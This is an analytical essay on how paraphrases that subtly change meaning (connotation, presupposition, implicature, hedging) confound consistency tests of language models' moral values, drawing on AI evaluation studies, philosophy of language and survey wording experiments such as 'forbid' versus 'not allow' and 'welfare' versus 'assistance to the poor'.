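# Paraphrases that do not mean the same: a confound in consistency tests of AI values

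## How a rephrasing test is meant to reveal a model's values

A consistency test of values puts one moral or political question to an AI language model in several wordings and measures how far the answers agree. Language models will give a verdict on almost any moral question, but a single verdict is weak evidence of a settled value because a different wording may produce the opposite answer. A verdict that stays the same across wordings is some reason to attribute a value to the model. If the verdict changes with the wording, testers usually conclude that the model had no stable value on that question.

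That conclusion depends on all the phrasings asking the same question, and paraphrases often don't quite do that. A rewording can use a harsher word or assume something the original left open. The model then receives a slightly different question and may have good reason to answer it differently. Experimenters call this a confound because a second variable (meaning) changes along with the one under study (wording) and could explain the result by itself.

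### The procedure

The tester picks a question and a response form, which is the format in which the model must answer (yes or no, labelled options, a rating, or free text). She then writes a handful of rewordings or has another model write them. The original and its rewordings make up the paraphrase set, which the test treats as one question. She gives the model each wording in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and repeats this many times, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Replies hardly vary at zero and vary more at higher settings. Finally, she sorts the replies into verdicts and compares them.

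In a hypothetical example, a tester gives a model two wordings of a question, 100 times each. Wording A is "Is it permissible to lie to a friend to spare her feelings?" Wording B is "Is it permissible to deceive a friend to spare her feelings?" The model must reply "permissible" or "impermissible".

### Flips, noise and divergence

A flip is a change in the model's answer between two wordings of a paraphrase set, and the flip rate is the share of comparisons in which a flip occurs. Researchers differ over what counts as one comparison, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without its definition. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question with four paraphrases, one of which changes the answer. The flip rate is 25% if each pair of original and paraphrase is a comparison, but 100% if it is the share of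 questions with at least one flip. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) includes a third count, which compares the answer to the original wording with the majority answer across the paraphrases. This count finds no flip in the example, because three of the four paraphrases keep the original answer.

A rephrasing test also needs a baseline, the noise floor, which is the rate at which a model changes its answer when the tester repeats the same wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They ran each one three times unchanged through four models, then edited the texts and ran them again. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 86.6%, which puts their noise floors at 3.9% and 13.4%. Small surface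 edits, such as changing a trivial detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts across the four models, and retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva read the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits as largely noise. This is less clear for individual models. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of surface edits, nearly twice its own noise floor, while DeepSeek flipped on 8.2%, well under its own. The floor is also probably too high for this comparison, because a dilemma counts toward it if any one of three runs disagrees with the others, whereas a flip is counted only if one new verdict differs from the majority of those three. The flip rate for point-of-view changes exceeds the floor however it is calculated.

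A model can answer a hard question consistently. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 50 clinical dilemmas, repeating each dilemma ten times per model. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, though a panel of 25 physicians split sharply on many of them.

Where each wording has many runs, a count of changed majority verdicts throws information away. A model that moves from 95% "permissible" to 55% has changed a good deal without changing its majority answer. Researchers therefore often compare the whole distributions of answers, commonly with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q:

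JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) · log₂[P(x) / M(x)], summed over the possible answers x

This measure is the mean distance of the two distributions from their average, M. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average penalty for expecting M when the answers come from P. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

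A model that chose its answers by coin toss under every wording would have a divergence of 0, so a low divergence does not show that a model has a firm opinion. The test also needs to measure how strongly the model favors one answer within each wording.

### From typos to moral verdicts

The idea behind these tests came into language processing from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a set of tests for language systems that includes the invariance test, which changes an input in a way that should not change the correct label and checks that the output stays the same. It was modelled on metamorphic testing, in which engineers check how a program's outputs relate to one another, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. One test swapped place names in tweets to airlines, since a complaint about a flight to Denver would still be a complaint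 if the flight were to San Jose. Google's commercial sentiment tool failed about 21% of those cases. The tester has to judge that the change is harmless, which is easy for a typo or a place name but not for some other edits. *Beyond Accuracy* lists "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" as a pair that a good system must tell apart.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied the idea to factual knowledge. They compiled 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on", and had models fill in the missing word. For each fact, they compared the predictions for every pair of patterns and calculated the share of pairs that agreed. The best model scored 61.1%.

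Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that their patterns are "quasi-paraphrases", which are looser than strict logical equivalents. This looseness was acceptable for two reasons. First, experts wrote and corrected the patterns, and a separate group of annotators accepted 95.5% of a sample as paraphrases. Second, the researchers measured consistency only on relations with a single correct answer, so a model that names NBC under one pattern and ABC under the other has contradicted itself even if "aired" and "premiered" differ slightly in meaning. Their results also show that a consistent system can be inaccurate, since a dummy system that always gave the most common answer scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy.

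Moral questions have no answer key, so a test that doesn't need one is attractive. In 2023 Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, surveyed 28 models on 1,367 short scenarios, half of them clear-cut ("Should I stop for a pedestrian on the road?") and half ambiguous. They put each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the options, and ran each form five or ten times. Their consistency score is 1 minus a Jensen-Shannon divergence generalized to compare all six answer distributions at once, and they also report how uncertain the model is within a form. The study makes equivalence part of its definition of a permitted change of form, and does not show that the six forms are equivalent. Scherrer and colleagues note that a model is hard to interpret if it is confident under each form but gives different answers under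 different forms. A model responding to real differences between the forms could produce that pattern.

Their forms vary the layout of the question and mostly leave the moral vocabulary alone. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) went further and reworded the questions themselves. They took 10,000 moral questions from an existing collection and had a language model, Vicuna-13b, write five paraphrases of each, with instructions that included "Do not change the meaning". They then filtered the paraphrases with an automatic score that rewards similar meaning but also different vocabulary, and a moral question's meaning is most likely to shift slightly when its vocabulary changes.

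Eleven models answered the paraphrases. A language model then wrote out the moral rule each answer seemed to follow, such as "you should keep your promises". Bonagiri and colleagues turned the rules into points in a space where similar sentences lie close together, linked the points into a graph, and used the graph to compute a measure they call Semantic Graph Entropy, scaled so that a higher score means more consistent answers. They also scored the raw answers this way, and the highest of those scores was 0.681, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They concluded that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent.

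It is hard to say how much of this was inconsistency. Human annotators judged whether pairs of answers had the same meaning, but Bonagiri and colleagues warn that no human fully monitored the paraphrased questions. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), scores the paraphrased questions on the same scale as the answers. The questions score 0.860, compared with 0.457 to 0.681 for the answers of five models, and the paper presents this gap as a sign of inconsistency. But 0.860 is an average similarity, and two very similar sentences can still differ in the one word that decides the moral verdict. Free-text answers also have more room to vary than short questions do.

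Bonagiri and colleagues also compared five repeats of one question with five paraphrases of it, at different temperatures. Raising the temperature made answers to the repeats less consistent but barely affected the consistency of answers to the paraphrases. They inferred that inconsistency is intrinsic to the models. But paraphrases that asked slightly different questions could give the same result, because lowering the temperature does not remove a difference in meaning.

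More recent models often do well on these tests. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five current model families each kept their verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, though ten pairs is very few. Researchers also still use the MoralChoice scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses them to test whether models give the same verdicts when the order of the options is reversed, and treats whether those verdicts are good as a separate question.

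### The inference

Put as an argument, the test runs like this:

1. The wordings in the paraphrase set are equivalent, that is, the same in everything that could properly bear on the answer.
2. Whoever holds stable values on a matter answers equivalent questions about it alike.
3. The model's answers to these wordings differ by more than the noise floor.
4. Therefore the model does not hold stable values on this matter.

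The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 3 is a matter of counting, and enough runs will settle it. Premise 2 is a claim about what it means to have a value. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), for instance, assume in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that having one requires consistency. The confound casts doubt on premise 1. If the wordings differ in some respect that matters to the answer, premise 2 no longer applies to them. The model may still be unstable, but the count in premise 3, however careful, is not evidence that it is.

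Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's point-of-view result shows how much can depend on premise 1. Their 24.3% flip rate is far above the noise floor, and they describe the retellings as preserving the moral conflict. But they also suggest that models treat the narrator's perspective as a cue to the social situation. If a first-person confession and a third-person report do imply different situations, some of those flips are answers to different questions.

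The assumption that paraphrases mean the same thing can also go unnoticed. *Framing Matters* (2026), a study of how a story's framing changes models' decisions, measures noise by how often decisions flip between paraphrases, and attributes only the flips above that rate to framing. Strictly, a noise floor is measured by repeating the same wording. If the paraphrases differ in meaning, the flip rate between them is too high a baseline and the study underestimates the effect of framing.

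### What the numbers in the example can settle

Suppose the model answers "permissible" in 80 of 100 runs under wording A. The tester repeats A and gets 78, but under wording B she gets 55.

| Comparison | Change in "permissible" | Chance that two single runs disagree | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against A repeated | 2 points | 33% | 0.0004 |
| A against B | 25 points | 47% | 0.052 |

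The 2-point change is ordinary sampling variation, but the 25-point gap is too large for that. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large between two batches of 100 runs less than once in a thousand tries. The majority verdict is "permissible" in all three batches, so a tester who compared only majority verdicts would record no flip. A tester who ran each wording once would see a flip 47% of the time, but would not know that running A twice produces a flip 33% of the time.

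Replacing "lie" with "deceive" lowers this model's rate of "permissible" answers by roughly 12 to 38 points at these settings, so premise 3 holds. The counts of 80, 78 and 55 are consistent with either of two explanations. Deceiving covers more than lying (one can deceive by a well-timed silence), and a respondent with settled views might judge the wider category more severely. Or the model may have no view about the difference, and the word "deceive" may appear more often near condemnation in its training text.

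The observed change can be written as the sum of the shift that the change in meaning warrants, the shift caused by wording alone, and sampling noise. More runs reduce the noise but do not separate the other two terms.

Meaning drift, the unintended change of meaning between an original and its paraphrase, can therefore mislead in either direction. For example, it can make a coherent model look incoherent. If the change from "lie" to "deceive" warrants a 25-point drop and wording alone has no effect, the model has answered both questions as it should, but the test marks it as unstable.

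A difference in meaning between two wordings can also hide real incoherence. Suppose a model scores 80 under wording A, and the change of meaning in wording B warrants a drop of 20 points. If some irrelevant feature of wording B, such as its rhythm or length, pushes the model 20 points towards "permissible", the tester sees 80 under both wordings and gives the model a perfect consistency score. A coherent respondent would have dropped to 60. Exact cancellation must be rare, but partial cancellation may not be, and a consistency test cannot show how common it is because it records only the combined effect.

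Opposite shifts can also cancel across questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests what models choose to protect first, with dilemmas such as a dog and a watercolour both out in the rain. Its paraphrase check of 262 prompts found no reliable change in how often four models put the dog, or its counterpart in other dilemmas, first. That is good evidence that the overall rate does not depend on the original phrasing. But a model that switched towards the dog on thirty prompts and away from it on thirty others would also pass, because the check compares overall rates.

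## What it takes for two questions to be equivalent

Premise 1 of the argument above treats the wordings in a paraphrase set as equivalent, but we can't check that without a standard of equivalence. Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* that language researchers have studied paraphrase for decades without agreeing on a definition. Some definitions require the same meaning in different words, some require roughly the same meaning, and some require only that both texts describe the same situation.

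Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, openly take the loose view. Like Elazar and colleagues, they use the term "quasi-paraphrase" for sentences that convey approximately the same meaning. They deliberately ignore differences in the speaker's attitude and in modality (words such as "must" and "might"), so they count "the buses seat 40 students" and "the buses cram in 40 students" as paraphrases. Several of the 25 kinds of rewording they list can turn a true sentence into a false one, including one that allows "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" to become "Google bought YouTube".

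Two annotators judged ten sentence pairs for nearly every kind of paraphrase. They accepted 80% of the changes of modality and 85% of the changes from active to passive, although Bhagat and Hovy say a change of voice is often the most faithful to meaning. Ten pairs are too few for fine comparisons, but the annotators clearly did not require logical equivalence.

This looseness may do little harm in a program that groups news reports about one takeover. But the meaning of a moral question often depends mostly on its modal verb. Changing "Must I report a colleague's theft?" to "May I report a colleague's theft?" turns a question about duty into one about permission.

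### Six standards, from loose to strict

By the loosest standard, two questions are equivalent if they share a topic. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) in effect applied something close to this standard in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, although one of them had checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. One of their 200 opinion questions asks whether higher education should be free to students. Its five paraphrases include "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" and "Should students have the right to attend university without paying tuition fees?"

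Someone may think free university would be fair but nursery schools need the money more. She should answer "yes" to the paraphrase about fairness and can answer "no" to the other four. Alhetelah and Ahmad score consistency as the share of the five paraphrases whose answers match the majority, so she would get 80% on this question. Their best model averaged about 91% over all 200 questions.

**Mutual entailment** is stricter. One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is true too. Two sentences that entail each other have the same truth conditions, which means that they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Questions are neither true nor false, but their answers are, so two yes/no questions meet this standard if "yes" to either one entails "yes" to the other. Here is a pair that does:

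- "Does the government spy on its citizens, and is that wrong?"
- "Is it wrong that the government spies on its citizens?"

A "yes" to either question is true only if the government spies and the spying is wrong. But the second question presupposes that the government spies, so the pair fails the next standard, **sameness of presuppositions**.

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted and does not ask about. The German logician Gottlob Frege described the idea in his 1892 essay *Sense and Reference* (Frege, 1948). He explains that "Kepler died in misery" presupposes that the name "Kepler" refers to someone, and so does the denial, "Kepler did not die in misery". If the sentence also asserted that Kepler existed, its denial would have to allow for the possibility that he did not.

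The spying questions differ in the same way. Someone who answers "no" to the first may mean that no spying takes place, whereas someone who answers "no" to the second concedes that it does and defends it. A respondent who thinks such spying would be wrong but doubts that it happens must answer "no" to the first question, and neither answer to the second fits her view. If she has to choose, "yes" comes closer, and a consistency test will record a flip.

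Two questions can share their presuppositions and still suggest different things:

- "Is it always wrong for a hospital to turn away a patient who cannot pay?"
- "Is it always wrong for a hospital to turn away a patient who cannot pay, whether or not she smokes?"

Every patient either smokes or doesn't, so the extra words exclude nobody. But a hearer will still wonder why the asker mentioned smoking, and may infer that the asker thinks it matters. An inference like this, drawn from the speaker's choice of these words over others, is called an implicature. The smoking pair therefore fails the fourth standard, **sameness of implicatures**.

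The term comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Sander (2019) gives two of Grice's examples in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*. In the first, someone wants to know whether Jones is good at philosophy and is told that he has beautiful handwriting and writes grammatical English. The hearer concludes that Jones is not good at philosophy. This depends on the setting, since the same remark about a calligrapher would be praise. In the second, "She was poor, but she was honest", the word "but" itself suggests a contrast between poverty and honesty. The mention of smoking works more like the remark about handwriting.

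The fifth standard is **sameness of connotation**. A connotation is the attitude or association that a word carries beyond what it refers to. Frege called it colouring, and his best-known example is that "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought. "Cur" also expresses contempt for the dog. Sander argues that colouring need not communicate anything. A French speaker who calls an old friend "tu" instead of the formal "vous" is following a rule of French and has no message to convey about the friendship. He counts register, as in "dead" and "deceased", as colouring too. So the following pair arguably shares its implicatures and differs in connotation:

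- "May a museum display a dead man's body?"
- "May a museum display a deceased man's body?"

The borders between these standards are disputed. Sander allows that the contempt in "cur" could count as an implicature. Picardi (2007), in *On Sense, Tone, and Accompanying Thoughts*, argues against Frege that tone contributes to what a speaker asserts. If she is right, two sentences that differ only in tone might not entail each other. The order of the stricter standards is therefore partly conventional.

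The strictest standard also requires the **same apparent purpose**. "Is it wrong to read a partner's messages?" and "14. Is it wrong to read a partner's messages?" have the same words and connotations, but the number makes the second look like a questionnaire item, while the first could come from someone holding her partner's phone. Apparent purpose differs from implicature in Grice's sense, because a speaker means to communicate an implicature but may reveal her purpose unintentionally.

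### True in the same worlds, but not interchangeable

Philosophers have studied the gap between mutual entailment and the stricter standards under the name hyperintensionality. They describe truth conditions in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Two sentences are necessarily equivalent if they are true in the same possible worlds. A context is hyperintensional if swapping necessarily equivalent sentences within it can make a true statement false.

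Belief seems to be such a context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a job applicant who has a 40% chance of succeeding, or a 60% chance of failing. The two descriptions are necessarily equivalent, yet people are more inclined to expect a good outcome when they hear the first. *The Logic of Framing Effects* (2023) explains cases like this partly by which beliefs are active in working memory and partly by what each belief is about.

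Frege noticed that someone who does not know that the morning star is the evening star can accept a claim about one and reject the same claim about the other. He concluded that, after words like "Copernicus believed that", an expression may be replaced only by one with the same sense, meaning one that presents the thing referred to in the same way. Saying that a model considers stealing wrong also reports an attitude, so two questions with the same truth conditions may not draw out the same attitude.

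Many philosophers think that basic moral principles, if they are true at all, are true in every possible world, as "2 + 2 = 4" is usually thought to be. "Slavery is wrong" and "Promises are binding" would then be true in all the same worlds, so by the possible-worlds definition each would entail the other, yet no tester would treat them as paraphrases. Mutual entailment is therefore a useful standard only when the questions also share a topic, which is why each standard above has to include the ones before it.

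Intensionalists deny that there are hyperintensional differences in meaning. As The Philosophers' Magazine's *Hyperintensionality* explains, they hold that necessarily equivalent sentences have the same meaning. A tester doesn't need to settle this dispute, only to know whether any difference between two questions gives a respondent a reason to answer differently. Even if "40% chance of succeeding" and "60% chance of failing" differ in meaning, it doesn't follow that an applicant is right to feel hopeful about one and gloomy about the other. (A speaker's choice between them may carry information, but that is a separate matter.)

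### A standard relative to the measurement

The most workable standard is that two wordings are equivalent for a given measurement if no difference between them could properly change the answer. A difference could properly change the answer if a respondent who understood both wordings could give it as her reason for answering differently, without any change in her values. For example, she could say yes to a question about lying and no to the same question about deceiving because deceiving covers worse things. A misspelling might change a model's answer, but it could not justify a different moral verdict.

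No fixed standard of equivalence works for every test. Mutual entailment is too loose, since it would accept the two questions about spying. Sameness of connotation is too strict for many tests, since it would reject the two questions about the museum. If the model must answer "yes" or "no", it's hard to think of a moral view on which the right answer depends on whether the question says "dead" or "deceased". But if the model answers in free text and the tester scores how formally it writes, the two questions are not equivalent, because a good writer matches the register of the question.

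Frege came close to this position in a 1918 essay. In a passage that Sander quotes, he wrote that "what is essential depends on one's purpose", and that a logician may disregard distinctions that matter to someone interested in the beauties of language. Bhagat and Hovy likewise expect a paraphrase's usefulness to depend on the application. Textor (2018) gives another reason to doubt that one test could serve every purpose. He argues that Frege's own test for whether two sentences express the same thought fails for everyday language, because everyday sentences also convey evaluations and hints.

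### Whether equivalence depends on a moral theory

One objection to the word "properly" is that it seems to make equivalence depend on which moral theory is right. Suppose a doctor can save five patients only if a sixth dies. In one wording, the question is whether she may kill the sixth patient, and in the other it is whether she may let the sixth patient die. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes alone, will answer both questions alike if the outcomes are the same. A deontologist, who thinks that some duties hold whatever the outcome, may forbid the killing and permit the letting die. It seems, then, that a tester would have to settle a central dispute in ethics before she could test anything.

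A consistency test measures whether a model's values are stable, not whether they are correct, so its designer doesn't have to settle whether killing is worse than letting die. She only needs to know which differences a respondent with coherent values might treat as reasons. Deontologists treat the difference between killing and letting die as a reason, so the two wordings do not belong in the same paraphrase set. But if she has good independent evidence that a particular model judges by outcomes alone, the pair is a fair test of that model, because permitting one and forbidding the other when the outcomes are equal would contradict that standard.

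The objection is still partly right. A person could hold, coherently enough, that promises made on a Tuesday don't bind. If every imaginable view counted, almost no two wordings would be equivalent, so the tester has to choose which views count. Including only views that people actually defend seems sensible, but deciding which ones qualify takes moral judgment, and two careful testers may disagree.

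If we define equivalence as mutual entailment, whether two questions are equivalent can still depend on which moral theory is true. Suppose consequentialism is true in every possible world. Then "she may kill him" and "she may let him die" are true in the same worlds whenever the outcomes match, so the possible-worlds definition makes the two questions equivalent. It does not if deontology is true. Sameness of truth conditions might not be enough for equivalence either, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions both ethics and omissions among the subjects where philosophers have proposed hyperintensional distinctions, which separate claims that are true in all the same worlds.

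### Whether any two wordings could pass

A second objection is that perfect synonyms do not exist. Bhagat and Hovy quote the linguist Eve Clark, who held that "every two forms" in a language contrast in meaning. If she is right, every set of paraphrases contains differences in meaning, and a defender of the model can attribute any change in its answer to one of them.

If equivalence meant perfect synonymy, Clark's principle would prevent any two different wordings from being equivalent. The relative standard allows wordings to differ as long as the difference is no reason to answer differently. "Is it wrong to buy stolen goods?" and "Is it wrong to purchase stolen goods?" differ in formality, but no moral view that people defend makes the wrongness of the act depend on the formality of the verb. If a model answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other more often than expected from its noise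 floor, the contrast between the verbs does not justify the different answers.

The objection does show that testers have to justify treating each pair of questions as equivalent. Many paraphrases fall between "buy" and "purchase", where the change of wording doesn't matter, and "kill" and "let die", where it clearly does. When a model changes its answer between two wordings, the change is weaker evidence of instability if their equivalence is doubtful, but a single flip rate counts every change equally.

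### Five rewritings under one label

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) shows how loosely the term "semantically equivalent" can be used. In the study, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each of 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing ten times, using each of five strategies twice. The paper calls these strategies "semantically equivalent yet stylistically distinct". None of the tasks it names is a test of values, but the strategies are easy to apply to a moral question. The examples in this table are invented and start from "Is it wrong to break a promise?"

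| Strategy | What the rewriting model had to do | Invented example | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic paraphrase | Reorganize the sentences and replace words | "If you give your word and go back on it, have you done wrong?" | Connotation, slightly |
| Added context | Insert several sentences of unrelated facts or fiction | "Honeybees can recognize human faces. Is it wrong to break a promise?" | Implicature, if the reader looks for a connection |
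| Changed style | Adopt a very different tone, such as that of a contract or an advertisement | "Does breach of promise constitute a wrong?" | Possibly truth conditions, since "wrong" may now mean a legal wrong |
| Ambiguity | Add hedges such as "roughly" or "in some cases", or conditions such as "if applicable" | "Is it wrong, in some cases, to break a promise?" | Truth conditions |
| Noise | Add typos, bad grammar and stray capitals | "is it wrogn to braek a Promise" | Apparent purpose at most, if the asker seems to be in a hurry |

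The hedged question differs in meaning from the original. Someone who thinks that breaking a promise is usually harmless can answer "no" to the original and "yes" to the hedged version, since one bad case is enough to justify the second answer. Xie and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep the core task intact but also to make the instruction seem "less strict and more open-ended", two demands that conflict when the strictness is part of the task.

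Xie and colleagues also measured how far each strategy moved an instruction from the original in an embedding space, where texts with similar content are supposed to lie close together. The hedged versions moved least, about 0.07 on average, and the versions with typos moved most, about 0.36. A tester who screened paraphrases of a moral question by this distance would keep the hedged versions and discard those with typos, even though hedging is more likely than a typo to change the correct yes/no verdict.

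The scoring makes the problem worse. A second model, Qwen-plus, answered all eleven versions of each instruction, and a third, Grok-4-fast, graded the answers for quality. Xie and colleagues use the spread of the eleven grades to measure sensitivity to wording. But their grading prompt includes only the original instruction, so Grok-4-fast could mark an answer down because Qwen-plus followed a hedge in the version it received.

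## How rewording changes connotation and presupposition

A hedge such as "in some cases" changes a question in an obvious way, but the effect of swapping one word for a near-synonym or an opposite is harder to judge. The best measurements of this effect come from opinion surveys of people. Survey researchers use a split ballot, which randomly assigns each respondent one of two wordings. The two groups are alike on average, so a gap between their answers too large to be sampling error must come from the wording. But nobody answers both versions, so a split ballot can't show that any particular person is inconsistent. We also can't tell from the gap alone whether respondents noticed a real difference in meaning or just reacted to a word.

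### Forbidding and not allowing

Donald Rugg's 1941 experiment is probably the most cited of these. He asked one group "Do you think the government should allow public speeches against democracy?" and another group the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the first group, 75% said the government should not allow the speeches, while 54% of the second group said it should forbid them. Opposition to the speeches was 21 points lower with "forbid", even though "not allow" and "forbid" seem to mean the same thing.

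Many researchers repeated the experiment, including Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1981). Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, Negative, and Bipolar Questions*, report that the effect's size and even its direction varied from study to study. Holleman had earlier pooled the results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and found a large average effect with a wide spread. A new experiment would therefore probably show the gap, but nobody could predict its size, and a few experiments would show it reversed.

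According to Holleman's *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999), the usual explanation is that the verbs have extreme connotations. "Forbid" brings to mind police and penalties, so someone who dislikes the speeches may still find the word too harsh to say yes to. In later experiments, described in *The Meanings of "Yes" and "No"* (2006), Holleman found that changing the verb changes how people translate similar attitudes into "yes" and "no". She concluded that the two questions are equally valid.

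Suppose a respondent's dislike of the speeches is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. She would say yes to forbidding them only if her dislike were 8 or more, and yes to allowing them only if it were 3 or less, so she answers "no" to both questions. A tester who treated the questions as opposites would record a flip, although her attitude hasn't changed. The verb changed how strong an attitude has to be before "yes" is the right answer. If this is what happens in the experiments, respondents are reacting to what the verbs mean.

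### Welfare and assistance to the poor

A larger effect comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Respondents say whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each area in a list. Since 1984, a random part of the sample has heard "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare". Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, reports that in 1984, 24.6% of those asked about welfare thought the country spent too little on it, compared with 64.0% of those asked about assistance to the poor. In 1985, the figures were 19.3% and 64.7%.

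*Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) shows that the gap has lasted, averaging 43.7 points over 15 surveys and about 29,300 respondents and staying above 38 points every time. Some other rewordings in the same surveys had almost no effect. Changing "the military, armaments, and defense" to "national defense" moved the answers by 0.7 points, and changing "space exploration program" to "space exploration" moved them by 0.1, so there must be something particular about "welfare".

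Smith tested two explanations. One was that "welfare" is a code word for race. If so, racial attitudes should be more closely tied to views on welfare spending than to views on assistance to the poor, but they were tied equally closely to both. The other was that "welfare" suggests waste and fraud. He found some support for this, because people who opposed welfare spending tended to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed assistance to the poor were slightly less likely than others to think so. The link between welfare and taxes appeared in four of the six surveys Smith checked, but vanished in 1985. He also looked up "welfare" in nine dictionaries, and none recorded a negative connotation, so someone who checked a paraphrase against a dictionary would have missed the difference.

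*The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (Rasinski, 1989) compares two explanations for why small changes of wording affect answers. One is that they change what the question means, and the other is that they sway people with weak opinions. If the second is right, wording should most affect people with little education and political moderates, whose views are presumably less settled. Rasinski's results don't fit that prediction well. In 1985, 67.9% of conservatives thought the country spent too little on "dealing with drug addiction", but only 43.9% thought so of "drug rehabilitation". Moderates answered the two almost identically, at 65.5% and 64.0%.

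Rasinski suggests that "rehabilitation" brings to mind addicts, a group with a bad reputation, while "dealing with" suggests taking action. A conservative may have a settled view on that difference. If so, people with firmer politics changed their answers more *because* their politics were firmer, which is the opposite of what one would infer from a consistency test. The comparison covers only one year and one topic, but Smith cites a later study by Rasinski and two colleagues that also found a larger drug-wording effect among conservative groups.

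### Whether the two labels name the same programs

Calling the welfare gap a wording bias assumes that "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" refer to the same programs. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017), a paper on statistical method, makes this assumption openly and calls welfare "simply another label" for public assistance to the poor. Huber and Paris, in *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption in Question Wording Experiments*, instead test whether respondents take the two labels to name the same programs.

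If respondents take the two phrases to mean different things, the supposed bias would be a difference between the questions. Suppose a man takes "welfare" to mean monthly cash payments and "assistance to the poor" to include shelters, food banks and job training as well. He thinks the country spends about enough on the payments and too little on the rest. He would answer "about right" when asked about welfare and "too little" when asked about assistance to the poor, and both answers would accurately report one stable view. If most respondents were like him, the experiment would have asked the two groups about different spending, and the 43.7-point difference would not show whether the word "welfare" lowers support for any given program.

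Smith's article contains some indirect evidence that the labels differ in this way. By the mid-1960s, dictionaries included a sense of "welfare" meaning relief payments, which are narrower than assistance in general. Food stamps, which are plainly a form of assistance to the poor, were about as unpopular as welfare. If "assistance to the poor" had made respondents think mainly of food stamps, it should have been unpopular too. Smith attributes the unpopularity of food stamps to an image of waste they share with welfare. That explanation is compatible with respondents having had different programs in mind for the two labels.

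A positive answer wouldn't prove that respondents were biased. They might take both labels to cover the same programs and still think harder about fraud when they hear "welfare". That would be a framing effect, in which people choose differently under two descriptions held to be logically equivalent, and it wouldn't necessarily be irrational. It is also hard to make sure that respondents have the same program in mind. YouGov says it applied "welfare" and "assistance" to the same program in a split-ballot survey, but one of its questions is about "most people receiving government welfare", and each respondent has to decide which programs that covers.

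### The rising crime rate

The General Social Survey also includes an accidental experiment on presupposition. One of its original items is about spending on "halting the rising crime rate". The definite description "the rising crime rate" takes for granted that crime is rising, which Smith notes was often false. The alternative wording is "law enforcement". Over the 15 surveys, the share of respondents who said the country spent too little averaged 10.2 points higher with the wording about rising crime.

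The gap was 12.3 points in 1994 and 4.6 points in 2004. Crime in the United States fell during the 1990s, and Smith suggests that more people may have realized that the presupposition was false. If he's right, respondents were reacting to the presupposition and not just to the word "crime". But he also suggests that "law enforcement" may have gained a better reputation over those years, and he sees no easy way to test either idea.

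The rewording also replaces an aim (less crime) with an institution, which further weakens the comparison. Rasinski suggests that "law enforcement" makes people think of the police, and so of parking tickets and corruption as well as safety. "Reducing crime" would isolate the presupposition better, since it keeps the aim and drops the claim that crime is rising. The survey used that wording only in 1984.

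### The same changes in questions put to models

Some paraphrases in tests of AI values are harmless. Moore and colleagues give "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" as an example, and it's hard to imagine a reason for answering them differently. But compare these two questions about undocumented immigrants, which Moore and colleagues removed from their own test because the meaning had changed:

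- "Should the government provide a path to citizenship" for them?
- "Is it the government's responsibility to offer a route to citizenship" to them?

The important difference between the two questions is the obligation, and the change from "path" to "route" hardly matters. Someone who answers yes to the first question thinks the government ought to provide the path, all things considered, and the reason might be justice, generosity or tax revenue. Answering yes to the second means believing that the government has a duty to offer it and would be failing at its job if it didn't. An economist who favors a path to citizenship because it would help the economy can consistently say yes to the first question and no to the second.

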